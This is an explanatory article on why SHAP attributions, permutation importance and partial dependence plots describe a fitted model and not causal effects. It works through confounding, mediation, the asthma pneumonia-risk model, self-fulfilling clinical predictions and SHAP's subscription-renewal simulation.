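# Reading Feature Attributions as Causal Effects: How the Error Arises, Where It Has Been Made and What Prevents It

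## What a feature attribution measures and what a causal effect is

A predictive model is a function, fitted to past data, that estimates an outcome from a set of inputs, called features. A bank's model, for example, might estimate an applicant's probability of default from income, existing debts and employment history. Modern models often combine hundreds of features in ways that nobody can work out by reading the fitted function, and feature attribution is a common way to examine them. A feature attribution is a score for one feature in one prediction. If an applicant's predicted risk of default is 12 percentage points above the average, the attributions might assign 7 of those points to the applicant's debts and 5 to a short employment history. The best-known attribution methods are the SHAP family, which use a calculation from game theory. SHAP is also the name of a software package.

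A causal effect is the change in the real outcome that follows when someone changes a variable from outside. Whether paying off the debts would make this applicant less likely to default is a question about the applicant, and the bank's model may not be enough to answer it. An attribution looks like a causal effect because both are reported as a signed number beside a variable's name. In general, changing a feature in the world will not move the outcome just because changing it in the model moves the prediction, but Dassen's *PDP and Causal Interpretation* describes how users are tempted to infer that it might.

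### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In SHAP the players are features, and the payoff is the gap between one prediction and a reference, usually the model's average prediction. The rule needs to know what the model would predict if only some of the features were known. A value function, v(S), supplies that number for every set S of known features. One common choice keeps the known features at their actual values, fills in the rest with values from other rows of the dataset, and averages the model's outputs; there are rival choices, and they disagree when features correlate. For a model with d features, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the Shapley value of feature j as

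φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves j out, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is the amount by which the prediction moves when j joins the features already known. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j. So the formula amounts to this: reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, note how far the prediction moves when j's turn comes, and take the average.

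Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies its two features, both equal to 1, with a reference point of (0, 0). Switching either feature from 0 to 1 leaves the product at 0, and then switching the other raises it to 1. The feature switched last is credited with the whole increase, so averaging over the two orderings gives each an attribution of ½. If the reference point is (1, 0) instead, the model and the prediction stay the same, but the first feature's attribution becomes 0 and the second's becomes 1.

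Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of these properties: the scores add up to the whole gap, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game. These are sensible requirements for dividing credit, but none of them involves the outcome Y. Once the model is fitted, SHAP can explain its predictions without any data on real outcomes.

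The calculation is simpler for a linear model, where the prediction is a constant plus b times x plus terms for the other features. If the value function fills in unknown features from the dataset as above, revealing x changes the prediction by b × (x − mean of X), whichever other features are already known. Every term in the average is therefore the same, so this product is the attribution.

### One number for the whole dataset

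An attribution applies to a single prediction. To describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, analysts use global importance summaries, which give each feature one number. They usually average the absolute values of a feature's attributions across all rows, then rank the features by the result. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) describes this as the status quo and warns against relying on the average alone, particularly where fairness is at stake. The average can hide large attributions in a few rows. In a linear model, for example, an allergy that adds 10 points to the predicted risk of the 1% of patients who have it scores about 0.2, the same as a feature that shifts every patient's prediction by only 0.2 points.

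Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, is calculated from a model's prediction errors, not from attributions. The analyst shuffles one feature's values across the rows, runs the model again and records how much worse it predicts. mlr3book's *Model Interpretation* recommends doing this on data that wasn't used to fit the model, to reduce bias in the estimated error. The lecture slides *Interpretable Machine Learning* apply the method to a model of bicycle hire, where shuffling the year raises the average absolute error by 816, and year ranks at the top together with temperature. Although nobody can set the year, the model depends heavily on it, presumably because it stands in for whatever else changed between one year and the next.

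A partial dependence plot is a curve showing a model's average prediction at each value of a feature. To draw it for temperature, the analyst sets the temperature in every row to 5 degrees and averages the predictions, then repeats this for 6 degrees and so on. In the bicycle example in Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, predicted rentals rise until about 20 degrees, level off, and dip slightly around 30. The chapter also mentions a way to turn the curve into an importance score by measuring how much it varies over the feature's observed values, so that a flat curve counts as no importance.

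### Three questions that share the word "important"

Someone who asks which features are important may want to know which ones change the model's output, which ones are associated with the outcome in the data, or which ones would change the outcome if somebody altered them. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, make nearly the same distinctions, following earlier work by Jiang and Owen. A variable can be important because it has a large impact on the fitted function, because it contributes to predictive accuracy, or because an intervention on it can change the outcome. They remark that only the causal notion is about the science rather than prediction.

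The answers can differ within one dataset. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) show this in *Null importance* by asking when a feature counts as irrelevant under each definition. Suppose two thermometers give identical readings and a model averages them. The model's output depends on both readings, but once one is known, the other adds no information about the outcome, so each is dispensable under a statistical definition.

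One of their simulations is closer to the problem with SHAP. Six hidden variables drive an outcome, and the model sees only a noisy copy of each. The copies affect the model's output, correlate with the outcome and improve the model's predictions. But they have no causal effect on the outcome, because changing a copy does not change the hidden variable behind it.

### Observing and intervening

Two expressions make the distinction exact. E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome among the cases where X happens to equal x. E[Y | do(X = x)], in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the average outcome that would result if someone set X to x in every case without changing anything X does not influence. A model with good predictive accuracy approximates the first expression, with all its features in the place of X, but people deciding on treatment, lending or policy need the second.

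Zhao and Hastie give the example of a student whose grade depends on the hours she has studied. A teacher can run the regression backwards, and it may estimate the hours quite well from the grades she observes. But adding a few points to a grade will not add any hours of study, so the backwards equation does not predict the effect of changing a grade.

The two expressions agree when a lottery decides each person's value of X. The people who get x then do not differ systematically from the people who get another value, so their average outcome is the average everyone would have had at x. Raskutti and colleagues set out the proof, which needs two further conditions. The outcome seen at x must be the outcome that setting X to x would produce, and the lottery must assign every value of interest. This is why randomised trials support causal claims. Hospital records, loan books and customer databases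 seldom come from lotteries, and in such data other variables make the association differ from the effect. This can happen through three arrangements of the variables.

A confounder influences both the feature and the outcome. Among primary-school children, those with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. A model that predicts reading scores from shoe size alone will give shoe size a substantial positive attribution, even though wearing larger shoes does not improve a child's reading.

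A mediator is a variable through which a feature affects the outcome. For example, setting an alarm earlier helps a commuter catch the train by getting them out of the house sooner. If a model already includes departure time, the alarm setting adds no useful information and may get an attribution of zero, even though setting it earlier would help a late commuter. Whether this happens depends on the attribution method. Raskutti and colleagues compared two methods on a simulated chain of this kind, using the same features and coalitions for both. SAGE, a Shapley measure of how much features add to accuracy, rated the earlier links of the chain as important, but MinSHAP, which takes a feature's smallest contribution where SAGE takes the average, gave them no importance.

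A collider is a variable that two others influence. For example, a car will not start if the battery is flat or the tank is empty. If each happens independently on one morning in ten, and nothing else goes wrong, the fuel level alone carries no information about the battery. But when the car does not start, the chance of a flat battery is 53%, and it rises to 100% if there is petrol in the tank. A model that predicts flat batteries from "does not start" and "fuel level" will therefore rightly use the fuel level, which will get a non-zero attribution despite having no causal connection to the battery. *cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses an example with the same structure, in which a feature gets Shapley credit only because the model also contains a variable that the feature and the outcome both influence. The misleading score in these examples comes from adding a feature to the model, rather than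 from leaving one out as in the shoe-size example.

### A drug that lowers risk and a model that scores it as raising risk

The confounded case is worth working through in numbers, because everything in it can be checked by hand. Doctors give more of a drug to sicker patients. Z is the severity of the illness, and U is everything else that sways the dose, such as a doctor's habits. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The dose is X = Z + U, counted from the average dose, so that a negative value means less than usual. The patient's risk score is

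Y = 2Z − 0.5X + noise.

Severity raises risk, and each extra unit of the drug lowers it by half a point. This is the truth, by construction.

A hospital fits a linear model to doses and outcomes alone because nobody recorded severity. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The variance of X is 1 + 1 = 2. Severity contributes 2 × 1 to the covariance and the drug's effect contributes −0.5 × 2, so the covariance is 1. The slope is therefore +0.5, while the true effect is −0.5.

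For a patient on dose 2 the attribution is 0.5 × (2 − 0) = +1. A doctor who reads this as an effect will conclude that the dose has added a point of risk, and that bringing it back to the average would take the point away. Doing so would add a point. The two numbers come out of the same equation:

- Patients who are seen to be on dose 2 have an average severity of 1, because severity and the other influences contribute equally to a high dose. Their average risk is E[Y | X = 2] = 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = +1.
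- If someone sets the dose to 2 for everybody, average severity stays at 0. Average risk is then E[Y | do(X = 2)] = 2 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1.

Both averages are 0 at dose 0, so in the observed data a dose of 2 appears to raise risk by one point, but giving that dose lowers risk by one point.

More data does not help, because it makes the estimate more precise but leaves it around +0.5. With noise of variance 1, the standard error of the slope is about 0.12 with a hundred patients and about 0.012 with ten thousand. Checking the model's accuracy on new patients does not help either, because 0.5x remains the best prediction from the dose alone as long as doctors keep prescribing the same way.

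SHAP's attribution is correct here. If the model is given a dose of 0 where the record has 2, its output falls by exactly 1, which matches the attribution. Attributions can support claims about how the fitted model responds to its inputs, relative to a stated reference. An auditor can use them to learn that a model relies on a feature it should not use, and an engineer can find a column that has leaked the answer. In partial dependence, the analyst does intervene, but on the model's input, so Molnar's chapter describes the relationship as causal for the model but not necessarily for the real world. Sarpong and Commey similarly write that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference distribution, and that the scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state and which hold even more rarely.

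Suppose the hospital now records severity. A linear model with both features has the same form as the equation that generated the data, so with enough patients it recovers the coefficients 2 and −0.5. For a patient with dose 2 and severity 1, the prediction is still +1, but the attributions are now +2 for severity and −1 for the dose, which matches the dose's effect. These attributions assume that unknown features are filled in from the whole dataset; another value function would split the same total differently.

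This repair can fail when severity is measured with error. If the hospital has only a rough severity score, equal to Z plus an independent error of variance 1, the best guess at true severity is one third of the sum of the dose and the rough score. The coefficient on the dose is then 2/3 − 1/2, or about +0.17, which still has the wrong sign even though the hospital measured the right confounder and included it in the model.

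Pearl's back-door criterion sets out when including other features is enough. In a causal diagram, the included features must block every path between X and the outcome that begins with an arrow into X, and none of them may be affected by X. Accurately recorded severity meets both conditions in the dose example. Zhao and Hastie point out that Friedman's formula for the partial dependence plot is identical to Pearl's formula for E[Y | do(X = x)] under the criterion. Both formulas fix X at x and average over the other features as they occur in the population. So a partial dependence plot can show a causal effect if the model predicts well and the remaining features satisfy the criterion.

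Zhao and Hastie try this on data from 506 areas around Boston to estimate how air pollution affects house prices. They assume that pollution does not cause any of the other recorded features, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these features block all the back-door paths. Plots from three different models then suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per ten million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from remaining confounding, and they say that the structural assumptions are their own subjective judgement. Without those assumptions, the plots would describe the three models but not the effect of pollution on prices.

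### Why a strong cause can score near zero

Suppose the coefficients are all correct causal effects and the features are independent, so that there is nothing left to confound. A global importance summary is even then not a measure of how strong a cause is. In a linear model the attribution is b × (x − mean), so the average absolute SHAP value is

|b| × E|X − mean|,

the size of the coefficient multiplied by the typical distance of the feature from its own average. The coefficient says what a one-unit change does. The other factor says how much the feature happened to vary among the people in the dataset, and an intervention is under no obligation to stay within that range.

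Suppose a model has two normally distributed causes, one with a coefficient of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the other with a coefficient of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The first has ten times the effect per unit but scores 0.08, against 0.80 for the second. Changing the units of measurement doesn't change the scores, because the coefficient shrinks as the spread grows. The gap is larger with permutation importance. Under squared error, shuffling a feature in this model adds 2b² times its variance to the error, where b is its coefficient, which gives 0.02 for the first cause and 2 for the second. The first cause's partial dependence plot keeps the correct slope of 10, but the observed data cover such a short range that the line looks like a dot, and a score based on the plot's variation is also tiny. In the drug example, a hospital whose protocol fixed nearly the same dose for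 everyone would find the dose near the bottom of its ranking, whatever the drug did for patients.

Epidemiologists knew of this problem long before SHAP. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, imagined a population in which everyone smokes twenty cigarettes a day. Every standard kind of study would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease, because the sick and the healthy would differ only in susceptibility. In a predictive model trained on that population, smoking would have an average absolute SHAP value of zero because it doesn't vary, and the top-ranked features would be markers of susceptibility to smoke.

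The problem is milder in real populations, which include non-smokers, but it remains. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001), a commentary on Rose's paper, cites figures from the first Whitehall study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer mortality, because most smokers do not die of lung cancer. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths in the cohort occurred among smokers. A summary that scores features by how much variation between individuals they explain will reflect the 7%. Someone deciding on a policy for cigarettes needs to know how many of the lung cancer deaths would not have happened if nobody had smoked.

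## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

A pneumonia project of the 1990s had detailed data on patients when they arrived at hospital but none on the care they went on to receive, the reverse of the drug example, where the hospital recorded the treatment but not how ill the patients were. The researchers, most of them at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, hoped to cut costs by identifying patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how a doctor who was unsure about home treatment would consult a model, ideally one simple enough to work out on paper.

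*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learned if-then rules. The data covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 features, among them age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

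Sending home someone who will die is much worse than admitting someone who would have recovered anyway. In one of their runs, Ambrosino and colleagues therefore penalized the rule-learning program thirty times as heavily for labeling a patient who died "low risk" as for making the opposite mistake. The resulting rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of those died, which met the 1% death rate the project's doctors had in mind.

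However, all 1,521 were hospital patients, and the 15 deaths happened despite hospital care. Both papers acknowledge this. Cooper and colleagues write that using such a model for triage requires assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They would have liked data from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but considered it unethical because it would have assigned some severely ill people to stay at home.

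### The rule, and what the researchers feared

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule-learning program produced a rule that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma than for pneumonia patients in general. Doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

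The neural networks were the project's most accurate models. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. The neural network scored 0.86 on one pneumonia dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the gap was only about 0.02 on the data described above. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern too, and that nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. Logistic regression had also picked up the pattern, but the researchers could change that model's weight on asthma.

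The harm was a forecast, and nothing in these papers suggests that any patient went home because of the rule. Several other parts of the story are inferences. Nobody demonstrated that the neural networks had learned the pattern. Caruana and colleagues' claim that asthma patients have a much higher risk outside hospital is medically plausible, but the data include nobody treated at home. The intensive-care explanation also came from outside the data, since none of the 46 features records what treatment a patient received. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) reports that this explanation emerged from conversations with physicians, and calls it the likely cause. The pattern may also have arisen partly because doctors admitted asthma patients with milder pneumonia than other patients, so that those in the database were less ill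 to begin with. The 1995 and 1997 papers do not print the asthma rule.

### A model whose terms can be plotted

Caruana, who had worked on the original project, returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, which has one curve per feature. A patient's score is the sum of a baseline and the height of each curve at the patient's value for that feature. This total is in log odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, and the model converts it into a probability. The 2015 version also has ten terms for pairs of features, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

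This model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.854 without the pairs, 0.849 and 0.846 for two methods that combine many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, but on these data, using a model the researchers could read did not reduce accuracy.

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these conditions also received earlier and more aggressive care. Other curves reflected how hospitals kept records. Predicted risk was lower for patients with no recorded value on a common kidney test, probably because doctors seldom order it for people who look healthy. The heart-rate curve had no data between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because the database codes both normal and missing values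 as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. Predicted risk also jumped at about ages 67 and 86. The researchers wonder whether the first jump is related to retirement and insurance, and whether the second occurs because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, though they think the second may be an artefact.

These curves are exact parts of the model. Caruana and colleagues shift each one so that it averages zero over the training data. The height of the asthma term is therefore also its SHAP attribution on the log-odds scale, provided that unknown features are filled in from the training data and no pairwise term includes asthma. Switching asthma from "yes" to "no" in a patient's record raises the score by exactly the amount the plot shows. The explanation described the model correctly, and the model reflected what had happened in the hospitals, but it would have been a mistake to use the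 model to decide which patients to send home.

### Right about the past, dangerous for triage

The causal graph can start with three variables: asthma, care and death. An arrow runs from asthma to death because pneumonia is more dangerous in damaged airways. Another runs from asthma to care because doctors treat these patients more intensively, and a third runs from care to death because the treatment saves lives. Care is therefore a mediator. A model without a feature for care attributes the combined effect of both paths to asthma, and in this case the protective path through care was stronger.

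Invented death rates can illustrate the consequence. Suppose that 90% of asthma patients go to intensive care, and the other 10% go to an ordinary ward, as do all patients without asthma.

| | If all had intensive care | If all were on the ward | If all stayed at home | With the care they actually got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 15% | 25% | 6% |
| No asthma | 3% | 10% | 12% | 10% |

Under any one kind of care, asthma patients die more often. But a model fitted to the hospital's records can only learn the last column, where they die less often. In symbols, it estimates

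P(death | asthma) = Σ P(care | asthma) × P(death | asthma, care),

where the sum runs over the kinds of care and the first factor describes the habits of the doctors. A triage decision needs P(death | asthma, do(care = home)), which is 25% in the table. If the hospital used the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, all the asthma patients would go, and a quarter of them would die.

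Unlike the attribution in the drug example, which had the wrong sign as an estimate of the drug's effect, the negative score for asthma has the right sign even as a causal effect if nothing else links asthma and death. In that case, having asthma did lower a pneumonia patient's risk in these hospitals, through the care it triggered. But a doctor deciding on admission changes the care and not the asthma, so the doctor needs to know the effect of the care, which even an accurate estimate of the effect of asthma would not provide.

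van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call the quantity in the last column a risk "under current care" and find it in tools that doctors use today. QRISK3, for instance, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and helps British doctors decide whom to offer statins. Its developers ignored the fact that some people in their data started taking statins during the ten years. Someone may therefore get a low score because similar people went on to take the drug.

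### Editing the asthma term

Caruana and colleagues propose repairing the model by hand, either by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for such edits and applies it to a pneumonia model of this kind. The paper calls removing the asthma effect a conservative edit because it gives these patients an average predicted risk, when one could argue for an above-average one.

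In the invented hospital, this would partly work. The predicted risk for asthma patients would rise from 6% to about 10%, above the cut-off, and they would stay in hospital. But their risk at home is 25%, and an expert redrawing the term has no data from which to estimate that figure. The predictions for all other patients would also still be of their risk under hospital care. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) makes this criticism of the 2015 paper: after finding that the assumption behind the model was false, the researchers adjusted some weights, even though the model was predicting a different risk from the one its users needed to know.

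Refitting the model without the feature can be worse than setting its term to zero, because correlated features absorb part of its effect. Wheezing is one of the 46 features. Suppose that it does not itself affect the risk of death, and that half of the wheezing patients have asthma but only 5% of the others do. In the invented hospital, asthma lowers the observed risk by 4 percentage points. A linear model without the asthma feature will then lower the predicted risk of every wheezing patient by 4 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 1.8 points. Wheezing patients without asthma, who never got the extra care, will look safer than they are, by an amount a reviewer could easily overlook.

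Setting the term to zero without refitting avoids this shift, but the model still has some information about asthma because another feature is a count of ten chronic conditions, including asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves would change if someone added or removed features and retrained the model.

Doctors can also miss terms that need editing. They noticed the asthma term because its sign contradicted what they knew. If heart failure doubled the risk of death from pneumonia, and close monitoring in hospital cancelled half of the increase, the heart failure term would still be positive, as doctors expect, and nobody would have a reason to correct it. A patient with heart failure could then fall below the cut-off for home treatment.

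*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) describes a more systematic search. Clinicians ranked groups of patients by risk from their own knowledge, and the researchers compared this with the ranking by actual mortality. A large gap may mean that the clinicians are wrong or that a hidden variable is affecting mortality. Treatment can be such a variable. Among deeply unconscious patients in the study, 28% of those without a breathing tube died, compared with 19% of those with one. But this method, too, flags only groups where the clinicians' ranking differs from the data.

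Caruana and colleagues have a reply to much of this. They say that the 1990s group could have fixed the asthma problem in a neural network too, but rejected the networks because it had no way of finding other problems they might contain, such as a similar pattern for pregnant women. In the 2015 paper, they also present their curves as a way to examine the data and raise questions for further study, not as causal effects. That is a fair defence of readable models, and the discovery of the terms for lung disease and chest pain supports it.

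Being able to inspect a model helps only if the reader recognises the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model from the covid-19 pandemic, fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults, in which current smokers had a lower hazard of dying from covid than non-smokers. The coefficient was visible to readers, and the researchers had warned against interpreting it causally. Policy-makers still took it at first to mean that smoking protects against death from covid, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies. A likely reason for the lower hazard is that the model also included respiratory diseases, through which smoking causes some of its harm.

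### Why recording the treatment is not enough

Adding the missing feature for care may not solve the problem. A New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk, fitted to more than 400,000 people, includes a feature for blood-pressure medication. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes and takes the medication, and the model predicted a five-year risk of 11%. When they changed only the medication to "no", the predicted risk dropped to 8%. That is not a reason for her to stop taking it. The prediction probably dropped because doctors prescribe the drug to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include.

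The pneumonia graph therefore needs a fourth variable, the severity of the illness, which confounds the effect of care as it did in the drug example. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) reports that mechanical ventilation appears to raise mortality in every intensive-care database it examined, and treats this as a near-certain sign of unrecorded confounders. To find candidates, it compares the notes of two patients, only one of whom was ventilated, and looks for conditions mentioned in only one patient's notes that might explain the difference in treatment. A pneumonia model with a feature for intensive care could similarly make that care look deadly.

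### When the model changes the treatment

If a hospital had put the asthma rule into practice, its doctors would have stopped giving asthma patients the care that made the rule true. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) work out when ordinary accuracy checks would reveal such harm. They consider one yes-or-no feature and one treatment that everybody or nobody received before the model was introduced. Afterwards, doctors treat only the patients on one side of a risk threshold. The paper calls the model harmful if a group does worse than before, and self-fulfilling if the model's AUC stays the same or rises.

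A model can predict accurately and still harm patients when it is used to decide treatment. In one example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The patients who lose the treatment die even sooner, and because the model had predicted early deaths for them, its AUC goes up.

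By their analysis, the pneumonia model would have been harmful without being self-fulfilling. If admission counts as the treatment, everyone in the data received it, but only high-risk patients would receive it once the model was in use. Deaths would then rise in the group the model rated low-risk, and the AUC would fall. In the invented hospital, if one patient in ten has asthma, the AUC of a model that uses only asthma would drop from 0.52 to 0.43. Monitoring could therefore have caught the error, but only after patients had died at home. A falling AUC doesn't prove harm, though, because it also falls when doctors successfully treat the patients a model flags as high-risk.

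van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a similar result about calibration, which means that among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, 10% have the outcome. In their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has been useless for treatment decisions. Either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment makes no difference.

Retraining on newer data may not help. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with a stem-cell transplant. Such patients stop getting the machine, more of them die, and the retrained model lowers its estimate to 0%. The asthma model might instead alternate between low and high risk. If asthma patients were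 sent home and died, a retrained model would rate asthma as dangerous, doctors would return these patients to intensive care, and the next round of data would make asthma look safe again. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

### Predicting the outcome of a stated treatment

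The alternative is to predict the outcome of each option the doctor is considering. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this as a pair of risk models, which predict the expected outcome with and without the intervention. For pneumonia patients with the same features, one model would estimate the risk of death on a ward and the other would estimate the risk at home.

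The home model is fitted to records of patients whom doctors treated at home, who were probably less ill than the rest. One correction is to weight each of them by the inverse of the chance that a patient like them would be treated at home. If only one in four patients of a certain kind stayed at home, each one who did counts four times, to represent the three who went to hospital as well. This gives the right answer if the records include everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome, and if some patients of every kind stayed at home. If doctors admitted all pneumonia patients with asthma, there are no home outcomes for that group to reweight, and any estimate for them is an extrapolation from other patients.

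Researchers are developing such models for more complicated decisions. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) deals with preventive treatment that doctors reconsider at each visit. It combines an ordinary predictive model of baseline risk with a separate model of the interventions' effects. For several interventions at once, this design reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.5 percentage points in a simpler version to 0.1. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) reviews methods that simulate what would happen if doctors' entire rule for deciding on treatment were replaced and the rest of the system stayed fixed.

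Cooper and colleagues planned to use a further study of both home and hospital patients to predict outcomes separately for each setting. They also outlined a trial that would be ethical, in which researchers would randomly assign doctors to have access to the model or not, then compare deaths, serious illness and the number of patients treated at home. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend similar trials for today's intensive-care models, with whole units or hospitals assigned at random. They add that such trials are expensive and can take years, during which patients and treatments may change enough that the model needs refitting and retesting.

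## The subscription-renewal simulation by SHAP's developers

In a simulation, researchers write the equations that generate the data, so they know the effect of every variable before they fit a model. They can then check the model's attributions against those effects, whereas nobody could check the pneumonia model's asthma score against the risk of home treatment.

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, is part of SHAP's own documentation and simulates a company that wants to predict which customers will renew a subscription. The five researchers were at Microsoft, and one of them, Scott Lundberg, is SHAP's original developer. A magazine version was available by June 2021, when the blog post *What I Read* linked to it. The warning is easy to find because it is one of only three general guides listed in SHAP's *Topical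 Overviews*.

### The invented company

The simulation generates 10,000 customers. The company records eight features for each: the discount it offered, its ad spend on the customer, monthly usage, the time since the last product upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, all interactions with the customer, and the state of the regional economy. It does not record two other variables. One is product need, meaning how much the customer feels a need for the product, and the other is the number of bugs the customer actually ran into. With the constants collected, a customer's log odds of renewing are

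7 × (0.18 × product need + 0.10 × economy + 0.08 × usage + 0.05 × discount + 0.015 × interactions + 0.005 × sales calls − 0.0025 × bugs faced + 0 × ad spend + upgrade term + noise − 0.40),

where the upgrade term is large just after an upgrade and then fades. The computer turns this into a probability and draws at random whether the customer renews.

Dillon and colleagues train XGBoost on the eight recorded features. XGBoost adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. SHAP's global importance summary ranks discount, ad spend and bugs reported as the top three features. The table compares some of the attributions with effects calculated from the equations.

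| Feature | True effect on log odds of renewal | What the attributions show |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | None (each bug faced: −0.0175) | More reports, higher prediction |
| Discount | +0.175 for the largest discount, 50% | Larger discount, lower prediction |
| Ad spend | None | More spending, higher prediction |
| Sales calls | About +0.27 per call | More calls, higher prediction, but by too little |
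| Economy | +0.7 from weakest to strongest | About right |

A manager who read the top three features' attributions as causal effects would allow more bugs, withdraw discounts and buy more advertising. None of these changes would raise renewals, and the first two would slightly lower them.

### Bug reports and discounts

Customers who need the product report a larger share of the bugs they encounter. In the code, a customer who encounters exactly one bug reports it if and only if their product need is above zero. Among these customers, those who report have an average product need about 1.6 higher than those who don't, which adds about 2 to their log odds of renewing. The bug itself subtracts less than 0.02. XGBoost therefore correctly predicts that customers who report bugs are more likely to renew.

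Discounts are misleading for a similar reason. The sales force offers larger ones to customers who seem likely to leave. In the code, a customer with a product need of −1 gets an average discount of 31%, and one with a product need of +1 gets 19%. The second customer's greater need adds 2.5 to the log odds of renewal, while the first customer's larger discount adds only 0.04.

Both are cases of unobserved confounding, so more data would not help, as in the drug example. Dropping the discount from the model would remove the misleading score, but the company would still not know whether discounts work. To adjust for product need, the company would have to measure it accurately, perhaps with a survey.

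The documentation of scikit-learn, another widely used software package, uses simulated wages to show how little a missing confounder can affect a model's accuracy. In its example *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, a college degree adds exactly 2 to a worker's hourly wage, and workers with more ability are more likely to have a degree. A linear model that includes ability explains 97.5% of the variation in wages among workers outside the training data, and a model without it explains 96.8%. But leaving ability out raises the estimated effect of the degree from 2 to roughly 3, as calculated from the example's code.

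### Ad spend and the effect of regularisation

Unlike discounts, ad spend has no hidden confounder. The company spends more on heavy users and on customers with a recent upgrade, and it records both usage and upgrades. For nine customers in ten, ad spend is 90% to 99% of monthly usage. The others had an upgrade in the last two periods, and the company spends an extra 1 or 2 on them. A tree split at an ad spend of 1 therefore separates exactly the customers with a recent upgrade from the rest, and below 1, ad spend nearly equals usage.

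The recorded features satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion for ad spend, so ad spend adds nothing to the prediction once usage and the last upgrade are known. A perfect predictive model would ignore it. XGBoost does not, and Dillon and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, which is any technique that favours simpler models to keep them from fitting the noise in their training data. If one feature can predict as well as three, a regularised model tends to use the one.

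A small linear example shows how this happens. Suppose usage has variance 1, ad spend equals usage plus independent noise of variance 0.01, and the outcome equals usage plus other noise. The correct coefficients are 1 for usage and 0 for ad spend. Ridge regression, a common regularised method, minimises the average squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared coefficients, it gives 0.66 for usage and 0.33 for ad spend. Splitting the coefficient nearly halves the penalty and adds only about 0.001 to the average squared error, so nobody would notice the mistake from the model's accuracy.

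*Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016) named this problem "regularization-induced confounding". *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) warns that the resulting bias can be extreme even if the analyst has measured every confounder and chosen the right form of model.

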